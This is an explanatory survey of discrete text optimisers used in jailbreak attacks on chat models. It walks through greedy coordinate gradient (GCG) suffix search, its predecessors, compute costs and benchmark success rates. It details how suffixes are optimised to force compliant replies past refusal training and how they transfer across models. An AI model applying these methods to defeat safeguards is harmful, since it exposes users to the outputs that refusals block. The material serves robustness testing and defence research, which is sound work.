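# Discrete text optimisers for jailbreak attacks: strength, cost and the gap to gradient-guided suffix search

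## The problem of searching for text that changes a model's answer

A discrete text optimiser is an algorithm that searches for a sequence of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model takes as input. The best-known use of these algorithms is the jailbreak attack. The algorithm appends a short run of tokens, called the suffix, to a request that a chat model would normally refuse, and keeps changing the suffix until the model complies. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a paper on a software library of these algorithms, also lists benign uses such as auditing models, studying model internals and recovering the prompt behind a generated image.

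The idea of searching for text that changes a model's answer came from work on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with a few gradient computations. Text models turned out to be much harder to attack. In 2023 the optimisers that needed little compute failed against chat models, and the one that succeeded, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for an attack.

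### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens and rarer ones are split into pieces, so "studying" may be one token or "study" followed by "ing". Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Newer vocabularies are larger. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 201,088 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and *Tokka-Bench* (2026) lists about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

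The model identifies each token by its position in the vocabulary list. As a one-hot vector, token number 5 is 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one in fifth place. The model multiplies this vector by a large matrix with one row per token, which picks out row 5. That row, typically a few thousand real numbers, is the token's embedding. All later layers work only on embeddings.

The model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

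### Refusals, and ways around them

Developers train chat models to decline some requests. After pretraining on a large body of text, a model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from written examples of good answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then pushes it towards answers that human raters prefer. In a mild example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the model declines and proposes constructive feedback instead. Such training makes a refusal very probable but leaves other answers possible, and an optimiser searches for text that makes one of them more likely.

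A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection it is a third party who has planted text in something the model processes for an honest user, such as an email. The same search algorithm can be used for both. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new optimisers, tested prompt injection by searching for a suffix that would make the model output the single word "Hacked".

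In either case the attacker controls only part of the input. A chat application's template puts a system prompt before the user's words and a marker that opens the model's turn after them, so fixed text always separates the suffix from the answer. Carlini and colleagues found that older attacks did much worse in this setting than their designers had reported, partly because the designers had let the attacker choose the tokens directly before the output.

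Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and with them its gradients, while one with black-box access sees only outputs, or at best output probabilities. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that the level of access determines which optimisers can run, since a method that needs gradients cannot run on a model that exposes only text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. White-box search is therefore mainly useful to people testing a model, and to attackers who hope that a suffix found on an open model will also work on a closed one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced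 GCG, showed that such suffixes sometimes transfer.

### The token-forcing loss

An optimiser needs a number to reduce. The usual choice is the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −∑ᵢ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_L that the optimiser may change. The target t₁ to t_T is the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, and i indexes its tokens. The term p(tᵢ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th target token, given the request, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. The formula omits the template, which is also part of the input but never changes. The optimisation problem is to find the x with the smallest L(x).

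Suppose a harmless request asks for a sentence about the sea, and the target is the three tokens "Purple turnips sing". With a random suffix, the model might give these tokens probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. Their product is one in ten million, so the loss (the negative natural logarithm of the product) is 16.1. If the optimiser finds a suffix that raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.38. Once the loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the product exceeds one half. Every target token then has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding must output the target word for word.

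The loss is easy to compute because the target is fixed in advance, so the model can score all of the target's tokens in a single forward pass without generating an answer. In this literature, "a model evaluation" means one such pass on one candidate suffix. However, the loss is only a proxy for what an attacker wants. In jailbreak work the target is generally just the opening of a compliant reply, chosen in the expectation that the model will continue to comply. The loss doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer is harmful, or even useful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that nobody can write such a property as a formal loss.

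### How many suffixes there are

A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000²⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁹⁰. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, the number is about 10¹⁰⁶. Each added token multiplies the number by the vocabulary size, which is why *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) calls the search for the best suffix a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions.

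Trying every possible suffix is infeasible, and even trying every one-token change to a single suffix takes a lot of computation. A 20-token suffix has 20 × 31,999, or 639,980, such changes. The GCG attack that Jain and colleagues took as their standard had a total budget of 513,000 evaluations across two models, which is not enough to try them all.

A longer suffix can help or hurt an attack. In an image attack, allowing larger changes can only help, because a gradient step takes the same amount of compute and the old solutions remain available. In a text attack, each added token enlarges the search space, and the optimiser can sample only a tiny fraction of it. When Jain and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that were also fairly fluent, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for 5.

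### Why images are easier

The size of the search space alone cannot explain the difficulty, however. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. There are far more possible images than suffixes, yet attacks on image classifiers take little compute.

Attacks on images take little computation because the attacker can follow the gradient directly and still have a valid image after each step. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a slight change would help the attack. The simplest method moves all the pixels at once, each by a small amount ε in its helpful direction, and does this only once. According to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), this requires one call to back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients. Stronger versions repeat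 the step with a smaller ε.

Pixels are also discrete, since a stored image can only hold whole numbers, but this causes little trouble for attacks on images. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) ignores the restriction, solves the problem with real numbers and rounds at the end. Rounding makes the attack slightly worse, and where that mattered, a search that changed one pixel value at a time repaired it every time. Rounding works because brightness 120 and brightness 121 are nearly the same. Tokens have no such order, so entries 5,000 and 5,001 in a vocabulary may be a Russian suffix and a punctuation mark.

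One can still compute a gradient with respect to the text's embeddings and take a small step along it. But the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens are isolated points in a space of several thousand dimensions and, as *MixAT* (2025) observes, a token's embedding plus a small change is generally not the embedding of any token, so the result cannot be typed as text. Moving to the nearest real token may undo the step entirely, or it may land on a word some distance away, whose effect on the loss the gradient did not measure. The gradient does give a first-order estimate of the effect of replacing token a with token b, namely the gradient multiplied by the difference between their embeddings, E(b) − E(a). This estimate is reliable over short distances, but tokens are seldom close enough together for it to be accurate.

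If this account is right, attacks should become easy once the attacker no longer has to use real tokens, and they do. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) replaced the suffix with arbitrary vectors fed into open-weight models, and updated all the vectors at once with plain gradient steps. Their attacks succeeded orders of magnitude faster than token-based ones. They broke every instruction in the test set on every model but one, and on Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, a single free vector was enough for 99.4%. These rates are generous because they count an attack as successful if any of the replies collected along the way complied. In one comparison, the rate was 100% by this count but 68.5% for a single attempt. The difference in speed is too large to be explained by the generous counting.

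Carlini and colleagues had made much the same point by attacking models that accept images along with text, among them Mini GPT-4, which passes images into Vicuna. By adjusting only the pixels, for at most 500 steps, they made every model they tried produce their chosen toxic phrases 100% of the time. The better of two text optimisers, which could adjust 30 tokens, succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna. The two rates are not directly comparable, because an image gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do. But the comparison shows that the language model behind both kinds of input could be made to produce these outputs, and that its refusal training was not what stopped the text attacks.

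### Strong and efficient

An optimiser's strength is easily confused with its efficiency. An optimiser is strong if it finds a working suffix whenever one exists, and efficient if it needs few model evaluations to do so. Exhaustive search is perfectly strong but would take too long to finish in practice. Taking one gradient step and rounding to the nearest tokens is about as efficient as an optimiser can be, but it almost always fails.

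Neither property is simple to measure. Strength concerns whether a method finds solutions that exist, and for most requests nobody knows whether one does. *Claudini* addresses this by using targets of 10 random tokens and suffixes of 15, which could in principle hold the target and an instruction to repeat it. To measure efficiency, Jain and colleagues propose limiting attackers by their number of model evaluations. A FLOP budget, which fixes the number of arithmetic operations per attack, is a finer measure because a pass that also computes gradients requires more operations than one that does not. Most published results mix the two properties. They report how often an attack succeeded within some budget, so a low success rate may mean that the method is weak or that it ran out of budget.

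Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that efficient text optimisers existed, but that these "have not been strong enough to attack generative models". They were referring to PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), which adjusts real-valued vectors and converts them to tokens. PEZ computes one gradient per step and needed 3,000 steps to find a prompt matching a given picture. It did well at that task and at finding prompts for classifying text. But when Zou and colleagues tested it on a chat model, PEZ never got the model to produce the exact target text, while GCG did so for 88 targets out of 100.

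GCG was strong enough, but Jain and colleagues estimate that it needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. They say one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image, and GCG's budget of 513,000 is about 100,000 times the upper end of that range, which supports their estimate. The comparison slightly overstates the difference because GCG used that budget to find a single suffix meant to work on two models at once, but adjusting for this would remove only a small part of the difference.

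This was the position in 2023, and the pessimism lasted. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still described discrete optimisation against language models as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". By 2026, *Claudini* counted more than 30 descendants of GCG, many of them designed to use less compute or attack more effectively.

The people who most want better attacks are often defenders, who need them for testing and for adversarial training. Surviving a weak optimiser is little evidence that a defence works, and Rando and colleagues argue that defenders of language models, unlike defenders of image classifiers, cannot search automatically for strong attacks tailored to their own systems. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacks generated against it during training. This is practical for images, where it takes fewer than ten gradient steps per training step, but a single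 GCG suffix can take hours on several GPUs.

The computation needed to search over text currently helps protect language models from attack, and Jain and colleagues thought that simple defences, such as filters for garbled text, might be worth having for that reason. They left open whether anyone could build much more effective optimisers. If someone could, they expected the security of language models to look more like that of computer vision, where simple optimisers break most defences that researchers propose.

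## Greedy coordinate gradient search, step by step

GCG changes one token of the suffix at a time. At each step it uses the gradient to list promising swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. All of these techniques existed before 2023. Ben-Tov and Sharif trace them to a 2017 attack on text classifiers, and they attribute GCG to subtle modifications of an algorithm from 2020.

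### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into categories. The method looks for small edits that make the classifier choose the wrong category. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a story about a South African township from World to Sci/Tech. Testing every possible edit would mean running the classifier once for each. HotFlip instead runs it once forwards and once backwards, and uses the resulting gradient to estimate how every single-character swap would change the loss.

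To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising partial solutions at each stage. For r edits to a text of L characters, this takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. An exact search would take b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where |V| is the size of the alphabet. HotFlip is less accurate than an exact search because it scores a series of edits by adding up their estimates and never checks the true loss before choosing. The attack still succeeded on more than 90% of stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes that the classifier made with 90% confidence. They also made the attack fast enough to use in training by simplifying it to make all its edits after a single backward pass. Training on these simplified attacks cut the full attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

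Replacing words was harder than replacing characters, since it usually changes what the sentence means. With rules to preserve the meaning, HotFlip found only 41 successful attacks on a film-review classifier, 2% of the reviews it tried. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem by adding a few tokens to the original text without changing it. To find a single "trigger" that would work on any input, they averaged the gradient over a batch of examples. They also began to check the estimates against the actual loss. For each position in the trigger, their algorithm lists the k tokens with the best estimates, then works from left to right and keeps the combinations with the lowest loss on the batch. Three added words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and ten cut it to 13%.

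The same team also attacked the language model GPT-2, using a trigger meant to work in front of any user's text. Such a trigger cannot force one exact continuation, because a good language model continues whatever the user wrote, so the team relaxed the goal to producing outputs that resembled a set of target texts. The task is easier in this respect for GCG in its basic form, which searches for a new suffix for each request.

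Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built *AutoPrompt* to study what a model had learned in pretraining. They turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions and searched for extra tokens that drew out the right answer. With these tokens, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It ranks the whole vocabulary by the first-order estimate, runs the model on the top k tokens, and keeps the best one. Shin and colleagues note that the ranking takes roughly one forward and one backward pass, while testing the top k tokens takes k forward passes.

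A few months before GCG, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the estimate in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Like AutoPrompt, their algorithm, ARCA, changes one position at a time and checks its top k tokens exactly. But AutoPrompt takes the gradient at the token currently in that position, while ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens placed there. The reasoning is that a first-order estimate gets less accurate farther from the token where the gradient is taken, so averaging over several tokens should give a better estimate across the whole vocabulary than using one.

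Each method had to find prompts that made GPT-2 produce a given three-token text. Some texts may be impossible to produce, so Jones and colleagues counted only those for which at least one run of any method succeeded. ARCA found a prompt 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. ARCA can also search for the output and the prompt together, which requires another change to the scoring, but the output was fixed in this test, so ARCA's advantage came from the averaging alone.

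Zou and colleagues went back to the plain gradient at the current token. Unlike AutoPrompt, which picks a position before testing any swaps, their method, GCG, tests swaps at all positions in the same step. They thought combining GCG with ARCA would probably improve the attack further, but kept to the simpler version.

### The loop

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks. In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix and repeated the following steps 500 times.

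1. Run the model on the request, suffix and target, compute the token-forcing loss, and back-propagate to get its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. For Llama 2 this gives 20 × 32,000 numbers, one for every token at every position.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Make 512 candidates. For each one, copy the current suffix, pick a position at random, and replace its token with a random token from that position's list.
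4. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The method is a "coordinate" search because each candidate differs from the current suffix at a single position, and "greedy" because it always takes the best candidate it tests. The lists in step 2 hold 20 × 256, or 5,120, swaps, which is 0.8% of the 639,980 possible single-token changes. The batch in step 3 tests about a tenth of those swaps. Every token in a list is equally likely to be selected, regardless of its estimate.

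In the published pseudocode, step 5 compares the candidates only with one another. If all 512 are worse than the current suffix, GCG still moves to the best of them, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

### The first-order estimate

Let u be the embedding of the token at one suffix position, and treat the loss L as a function of u with everything else held fixed. If u changes by a vector δ, the Taylor expansion of the loss is

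L(u + δ) = L(u) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here g is the gradient of the loss at u, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient itself changes as u moves. Replacing token a with token b means δ = E(b) − E(a), where E gives a token's embedding. Dropping every term after the first-order one leaves

L(b) − L(a) ≈ g·(E(b) − E(a))

where L(a) and L(b) stand for the loss with each token in place.

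GCG ranks tokens by the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which gives the same order as the estimate above. The embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding matrix, so by the chain rule the gradient's entry for token v is g·E(v). The estimate is the entry for b minus the entry for a, and the entry for a is the same for every replacement, so it doesn't affect the ranking. All the estimates for a position come from multiplying g by the embedding matrix, which Wallace and colleagues found took less computation than a forward pass on every model they considered.

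The estimate's error comes from the terms it leaves out. Halving the step δ halves the first-order term but quarters the second-order one, so image attacks keep the error small by taking small steps. A token swap has to cover the full distance between two embeddings. In a deep network the loss generally curves over that distance, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't measure that curvature.

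The estimate is also biased towards tokens whose embeddings are far from that of the current token, a, and it is least reliable for those swaps. The product g·(E(b) − E(a)) grows with the distance between the two embeddings, so among tokens in the same direction from a, the furthest always gets the largest predicted gain.

### A worked example

Suppose the request is "Name a colour", the target is the single token "Purple", and the suffix has two positions. The vocabulary has four tokens, and each embedding is just one number: sea is 0, lamp is 1, plum is 2 and moss is 5. Write u₁ and u₂ for the embeddings at the two positions, and let the loss be

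L = 0.1 + 0.5(u₁ − 2)² + 0.3(u₂ − 1)²

A real model's loss is far more complicated, but this one has the curvature that causes the trouble. The search starts from "sea sea", where the loss is 2.4 and "Purple" has a probability of 9%. The gradient is −2 at the first position and −0.6 at the second. Multiplying the gradient at each position by the change in embedding gives the estimates below.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss after the swap |
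|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to moss | −10.0 | 4.9 |
| Position 1 to plum | −4.0 | 0.4 |
| Position 1 to lamp | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| Position 2 to moss | −3.0 | 6.9 |
| Position 2 to plum | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Position 2 to lamp | −0.6 | 2.1 |

The gradient ranks moss first at position 1, with a predicted fall of 10. That would take the loss to −7.6, which is impossible because a negative log-probability cannot be less than zero. The swap actually doubles the loss and leaves "Purple" with a probability below 1%. Suppose GCG instead lists two tokens per position, which are moss and plum at both, and computes the exact loss for all four resulting swaps. Plum at position 1 gives by far the lowest loss, so the suffix becomes "plum sea", with a loss of 0.4 and a probability of 67%.

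Exact evaluation cannot find a good token that the gradient leaves off the list, as the next step shows. Position 1 now has its best token, and the best token for position 2 is lamp. But the gradient at position 2 is still −0.6, so the list is again moss and plum, and GCG does not test lamp. The best candidate is "plum plum", whose loss is also 0.4. GCG moves there anyway, because it takes the best candidate even when the loss does not fall. From plum, the gradient at position 2 is +0.6, so the list is now sea and lamp, and the third step finds "plum lamp", with a loss of 0.1 and a probability of 90%. A search that accepted only strict improvements would have stopped at 0.4, unless it used longer lists.

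### What sampling all positions adds

The same example shows how AutoPrompt can waste a step. If it happens to choose position 2 first, it tests "sea moss" and "sea plum", with losses of 6.9 and 2.4, and neither lowers the loss. GCG tests swaps at both positions and finds the good one at position 1.

To measure the effect on real models, Zou and colleagues ran both algorithms on three tasks, with the same number of candidates per step. In the first, the model had to produce an exact target text, 16 tokens long on average. In the second, it had to make a reasonable attempt at a request it would normally refuse, with a separate suffix for each request. In the third, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones.

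| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target text | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact target text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Compliance, one suffix per request | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Compliance, one suffix per request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| Compliance, one suffix for new requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| Compliance, one suffix for new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

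The two algorithms perform almost equally well on the easy task but very differently on the hard one. Vicuna has weak safeguards, so either algorithm could get it to comply. AutoPrompt's result on Vicuna also means that an optimiser that could jailbreak some chat models existed three years before GCG, although nobody seems to have noticed.

The comparison may overstate how much the choice of position matters by itself. Both algorithms used a batch size of 512 and lists of 256 tokens per position. If AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, it has only 256 different swaps to test, so these settings, taken literally, make at least half of its evaluations repeats. GCG has 5,120 possible swaps and would seldom repeat one. Longer lists would have avoided AutoPrompt's repeats, but only by adding tokens that the gradient ranked lower.

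To find one suffix for many requests, GCG adds up their gradients to make its lists, after limiting each gradient to length one so that no single request dominates. It then picks the candidate with the lowest total loss. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Gradients can also be summed across several models if they share a tokeniser, because the gradients then refer to the same list of tokens. In a run on four open models, the suffix's success against other, closed models rose during the first half and then began to decline, although the loss on the four models was still slowly falling.

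### What one run costs

A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 model evaluations. Computing the gradient adds one evaluation per step, which brings the total to 256,500. Using two models doubles this to 513,000, the standard budget that Jain and colleagues used.

The usual rule for converting evaluations into arithmetic operations is that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. On a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If the template, request, suffix and target together come to 80 tokens, one evaluation takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations. At that length, the whole search for a 20-token suffix processes about 20 million tokens and takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

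Gradients take up very little of this compute. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each gradient takes about as much as three forward passes, compared with 512 for checking the candidates. Over the run, gradients account for 1,500 of 257,500 forward-pass equivalents, or 0.6%. The true share may be smaller, because the two-to-one ratio includes computing gradients for the model's weights, which an attack does not need.

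The gradient still determines how many evaluations GCG needs. Without it, finding the best single swap would take 639,980 evaluations per step, 1,250 times as many as the 512 GCG uses. If the gradient were more reliable, GCG would need far fewer than 512. Computing the same gradient faster would reduce the total compute by almost nothing. Later variants of GCG therefore mostly try to evaluate fewer candidates or to use less compute on each evaluation.

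Optimising one suffix for many requests takes more computation, because the search must test each candidate on every request. With 25 requests, a full run could take up to 6.4 million evaluations. The search needs fewer if it adds the requests gradually, and how many fewer depends on how soon each one succeeds.

### How good the estimate is

If the first-order estimate were accurate, the tokens it ranks highest would lower the loss most often. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested whether they do in a different use of GCG, feature visualisation, which means searching for a text that makes a chosen internal feature of a model respond as strongly as possible. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The loss was the negative of the feature's response.

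The researchers took saved GCG runs for 50 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B and generated fresh swaps at each step. In the first test, they drew the swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded the rank of every token that improved the loss. The successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks, but the best ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total reduction in loss.

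This result is strong evidence against using the estimate as a fine ranking, but it reveals little about how well the estimate works as a filter, because all the swaps in that test came from the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did succeed more often. They also tried tokens that the model itself considered likely at that point in the text. Among those that helped, one cluster was at the top of the gradient's ranking and another, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom.

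GCG's design fits this fairly well. It uses the gradient to discard most of the vocabulary, samples uniformly from the remaining tokens, and chooses among the resulting candidates by exact evaluation. The uneven sizes of the improvements suggest that sampling the top ranks more often might work better.

How far these findings apply to jailbreaks is uncertain. Some features respond to only one or a few tokens, and Cardoso and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. A gradient can offer little guidance when almost no token activates the feature. The token-forcing loss depends on the probabilities of several target tokens, which many different suffix tokens can slightly raise or lower, so the gradient estimate may work better for jailbreaks.

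The same experiments showed how much GCG's results vary by chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran the search several times from the same starting text, changing only the random sampling of swaps. The median gap between the best and worst outcome was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the strongest response the feature gives to any text in a large dataset. They conclude that GCG is prone to local minima, which are texts that no available single swap improves even though better texts exist. Starting from text the model had generated beat starting from a random string of tokens in 62% of comparisons.

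### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

GCG uses the gradient only as a rough filter, so an approximate gradient may be enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) removed the backward pass from GCG. They trained a linear regression to predict the gradient from the activations at layer 18, which are vectors the model already computes for each token during the forward pass. The training data came from GCG runs on 80 requests. At each step they saved the suffix and its true gradient, and they added variants with one token changed at random, for 16,640 examples in all. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the exact evaluation of candidates.

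The predicted gradient worked about as well as the real one. The success rates below are for 320 new requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing models.

| Model | True gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

All of these differences are well within the margin of error. The runs lasted only 25 steps, which probably explains why Llama 2 resisted the attacks better here than in 2023. A single random suffix with no search succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama 2, so most of the attacks' success came from the search.

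Ciosek and colleagues also report that their version completed 1.5 to 3 times as many attacks per second. This seems inconsistent with a standard run, where removing the gradient completely would save less than 1% of the computation. For a speed-up of that size, the gradient must have taken between a third and two thirds of the running time. This could happen with a much smaller batch of candidates, or if the software spent a lot of time on something other than arithmetic. A run with 512 candidates per step would probably not speed up as much. The predictor also has to be retrained for each model and each type of request.

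The success rate barely moved, which is the more informative result. Ciosek and colleagues argue that the prediction only has to get enough useful tokens onto the lists, since the final choice is based on exact evaluation. This agrees with what Cardoso and colleagues found about ranks within the shortlist. Neither team compared GCG with a version that draws candidates at random from the whole vocabulary but keeps the exact evaluation. That comparison would show how much the gradient contributes to a jailbreak. The random suffixes in the HarmBench test can't show this, because nobody selected among them by loss. Some later optimisers use no gradients, and a few of them match GCG.

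### Results on newer models

GCG is still the standard white-box attack, but its success varies widely between models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested it with 100 harmful requests on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters each, with GPT-4 judging the answers. GCG succeeded on 94% of requests with Mistral, 91% with Vicuna, 45% with Qwen2.5, 40% with Llama 2 and 11% with DeepSeek's chat model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported 99% for Vicuna and 56% for Llama 2. Both new figures are lower, but the requests, the judge and the version of Vicuna may all have differed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the attack has changed.

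GCG's measured success rate can depend heavily on how answers are judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and scored the answers in two ways. GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 62.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged whether the answer was actually harmful.

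By the stricter measure, GCG succeeded 39.9% of the time on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and only 4.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to attack because their loss has a more complicated shape. But they tested only three models, each from a different developer, so many other differences could explain the gap, including safety training. To limit computation, the team also used only 100 candidates and 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a twelfth of the original 256,000. With so few evaluations, a 4% success rate could mean either that the model resists suffix attacks or that the search stopped too early to find them.

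## Telling a weak optimiser from a robust model

Tan and colleagues report a 4.0% success rate on gpt-oss-20b. That figure alone, like any low success rate, is not enough to tell whether the model resisted the attack or the search missed a suffix that would have worked.

A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model is robust. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used ARCA to attack LLaMA, which had no safety training, and Vicuna, which did. When the 30 tokens ARCA could choose came after the user's question, it made LLaMA produce a toxic phrase 61% of the time. With the tokens before the question, it succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. If these last two rates measured robustness, LLaMA would be more robust than Vicuna. Since LLaMA had no refusal training to explain the failure, the better explanation is that ARCA was bad at controlling the output when its tokens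 were further from it.

### Tasks with a known solution

To find out whether the search or the model is responsible, Carlini and colleagues tested optimisers on tasks that they knew had a solution, an approach that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022. If a search fails on such a task, the search is too weak. The team used GPT-2, which is small enough for brute force, and built each task backwards:

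1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it and record what GPT-2 produces next. The team tried every sequence of a given length, or a million random ones if there were too many.
3. Keep the text if the output is nearly always the same but occasionally differs. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it would probably be a closing bracket.
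4. Make the rarest output the target, and have the optimiser search for a sequence that produces it.

An optimiser passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target, even if brute force found a different one. The eight sets of tasks had 2, 5, 10 or 20 free tokens and targets of different lengths. In every set, about one sequence in a million produced the target. The team ran ARCA and GBDA, an older method that optimises token probabilities instead of tokens, and then gave both extra tokens.

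| Tokens the optimiser could choose | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force had | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force solves every task by construction, so any success rate below 100% is a failure of the search. ARCA failed on almost nine in ten tasks, and still failed on more than two thirds when given ten times the tokens.

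One sequence in a million is not especially rare for this field. Random guessing would take a million evaluations on average to find one. With 256,000 guesses, the number of candidates in a standard GCG run, it would solve about 23% of the tasks, twice ARCA's rate. This doesn't prove that ARCA is worse than guessing, because the tests had no limit on evaluations and ARCA may have used far fewer.

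The test works better for exposing weak optimisers than for certifying strong ones. GPT-2 is easier to attack than a modern chat model, so an optimiser that fails on it will probably fail on harder models too, but passing is only weak evidence that it will succeed on them. Repeating the brute-force step on a large model would take too much computation.

The same team's attacks through images always succeeded, so the models can be compared by, for example, how much the image had to change. The average change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models, so LLaVA was the easiest to attack. The ARCA and GBDA results don't allow such a comparison, because any difference between two models might have come from the search rather than the models.

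Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would break aligned models, and GCG confirmed this on Vicuna a month later. They also proposed that an attack should pass their tests before anyone relies on it to evaluate a model.

### Counting computation

A fair comparison gives every optimiser the same compute budget, which should not be set by the number of steps because steps differ in how much computation they take. A GCG step with 512 candidates takes about as much computation as 515 forward passes, counting the gradient as three. A PEZ step, which computes one gradient and tests no candidates, takes about three. If both ran for 500 steps, GCG would use about 170 times as much computation as PEZ.

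The two large benchmarks of 2026 instead fix the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Both count them as Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) did in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, with a standard approximation:

Forward pass: 2N(i + o)

Backward pass: 4N(i + o)

N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, and i and o are the numbers of input and output tokens.

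For example, with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 15-token suffix and a 10-token target, one evaluation takes 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, ignoring the chat template. A budget of 10¹⁷ operations allows about 286,000 evaluations, which is 555 steps of GCG or 95,000 steps of a method like PEZ.

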